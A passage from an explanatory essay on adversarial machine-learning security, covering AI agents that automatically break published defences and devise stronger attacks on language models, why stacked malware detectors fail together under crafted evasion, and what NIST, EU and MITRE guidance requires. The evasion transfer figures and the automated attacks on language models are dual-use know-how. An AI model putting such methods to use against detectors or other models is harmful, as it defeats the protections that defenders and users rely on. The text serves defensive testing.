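In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without human help. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set of simplified ones written as exercises, largely because the code from real research is untidy. AI models have improved much since then, so agents can probably break more of the real defences now.

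AI agents can also improve attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them. The results carried over to models the agent had not used in its search.

These tools should make proper testing easier for defenders, who have often skipped it because it takes expert time. A developer can now run an automated attacker against a defence before publishing or deploying it. A successful attack shows that the defence fails, but a human expert may still break a defence that the automated attacker cannot. Attackers will have the same tools, which weakens the argument that criminals avoid these methods because they take too much skill.

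### Why two detectors can fail together

Since no single defence is reliable, companies combine several. The usual argument for this assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If two detectors each miss 5% of malware, together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Out of 10,000 malicious files, each detector alone would miss 500, and only 25 would get past both. But the second number in the multiplication should be the share that the second detector misses *among files that have already passed the first*. Suppose an attacker crafts files so that 90% pass the first detector, and 60% of those also pass the second. Then

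0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%

and 5,400 of the 10,000 get through. A company that relied on the first calculation would underestimate its losses by a factor of more than 200.

The 60% figure is hypothetical, but transfer tests suggest that it is plausible. In the *REPLICANT* experiments, malware crafted to fool one Android detector also fooled another of the same design, trained on different data, 59.4% of the time. When the detectors differed in design, features and the period their training data covered, the rate was still 41.3%. Files that weren't crafted to fool a particular model can also evade several detectors at once, as the evasive malware in EMBER2024 did.

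Adding a second detector that works very differently from the first helps, but less if the attacker can query it. One of the seven Android detectors was trained with reinforcement learning, very differently from the others. Only 4.2% of the malware crafted to fool dissimilar detectors also evaded this one. The rate rose to 41.1% when the attacker could submit up to 20 versions of each file and see the verdicts.

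Li, Akil and Bertino suggest combining a detector hardened against PGD with one hardened against MalGuise and flagging a file if either detector flags it, but they have not tested this. An attacker would have to defeat both detectors, but there would also be more false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files would together flag almost 2% if their mistakes were independent. Combining models also doesn't guarantee robustness, since one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was a group of models trained to differ from one another.

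The best second layer is one the attacker's change does not affect. Text added to the end of a file can fool a scanner that reads the file, but it does not change what the program does, so a behaviour monitor can still catch it. A company should test a second layer on files that have already got past the first to find out whether it is worth having.

### What official guidance asks of operators

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document how secure and resilient their AI systems are, and be able to switch off any that do not perform as intended. The European Union's AI Act legally requires protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, a category that probably excludes most virus scanners and email filters. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is more practical, with 32 mitigations for 84 attack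 techniques in the version cited in *Auto-ART* (2026).

None of these documents specifies how robust a malware detector has to be. Tekeste and colleagues point out that standards and regulations provide no direct technical assurance and only require organisations to check for robustness and enforce it. A company could therefore follow the procedures and still have a detector that fails its first adaptive attack. Tekeste and colleagues recommend testing with strong adaptive attacks, and reporting accuracy with and without an attack and how many queries the attacker could make. A customer can ask a vendor for the same information.

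In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues name the three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up best: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's answers over a whole range of inputs. They warn that the first two reduce accuracy and that the third takes so much computation that it is hard to use on large models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.
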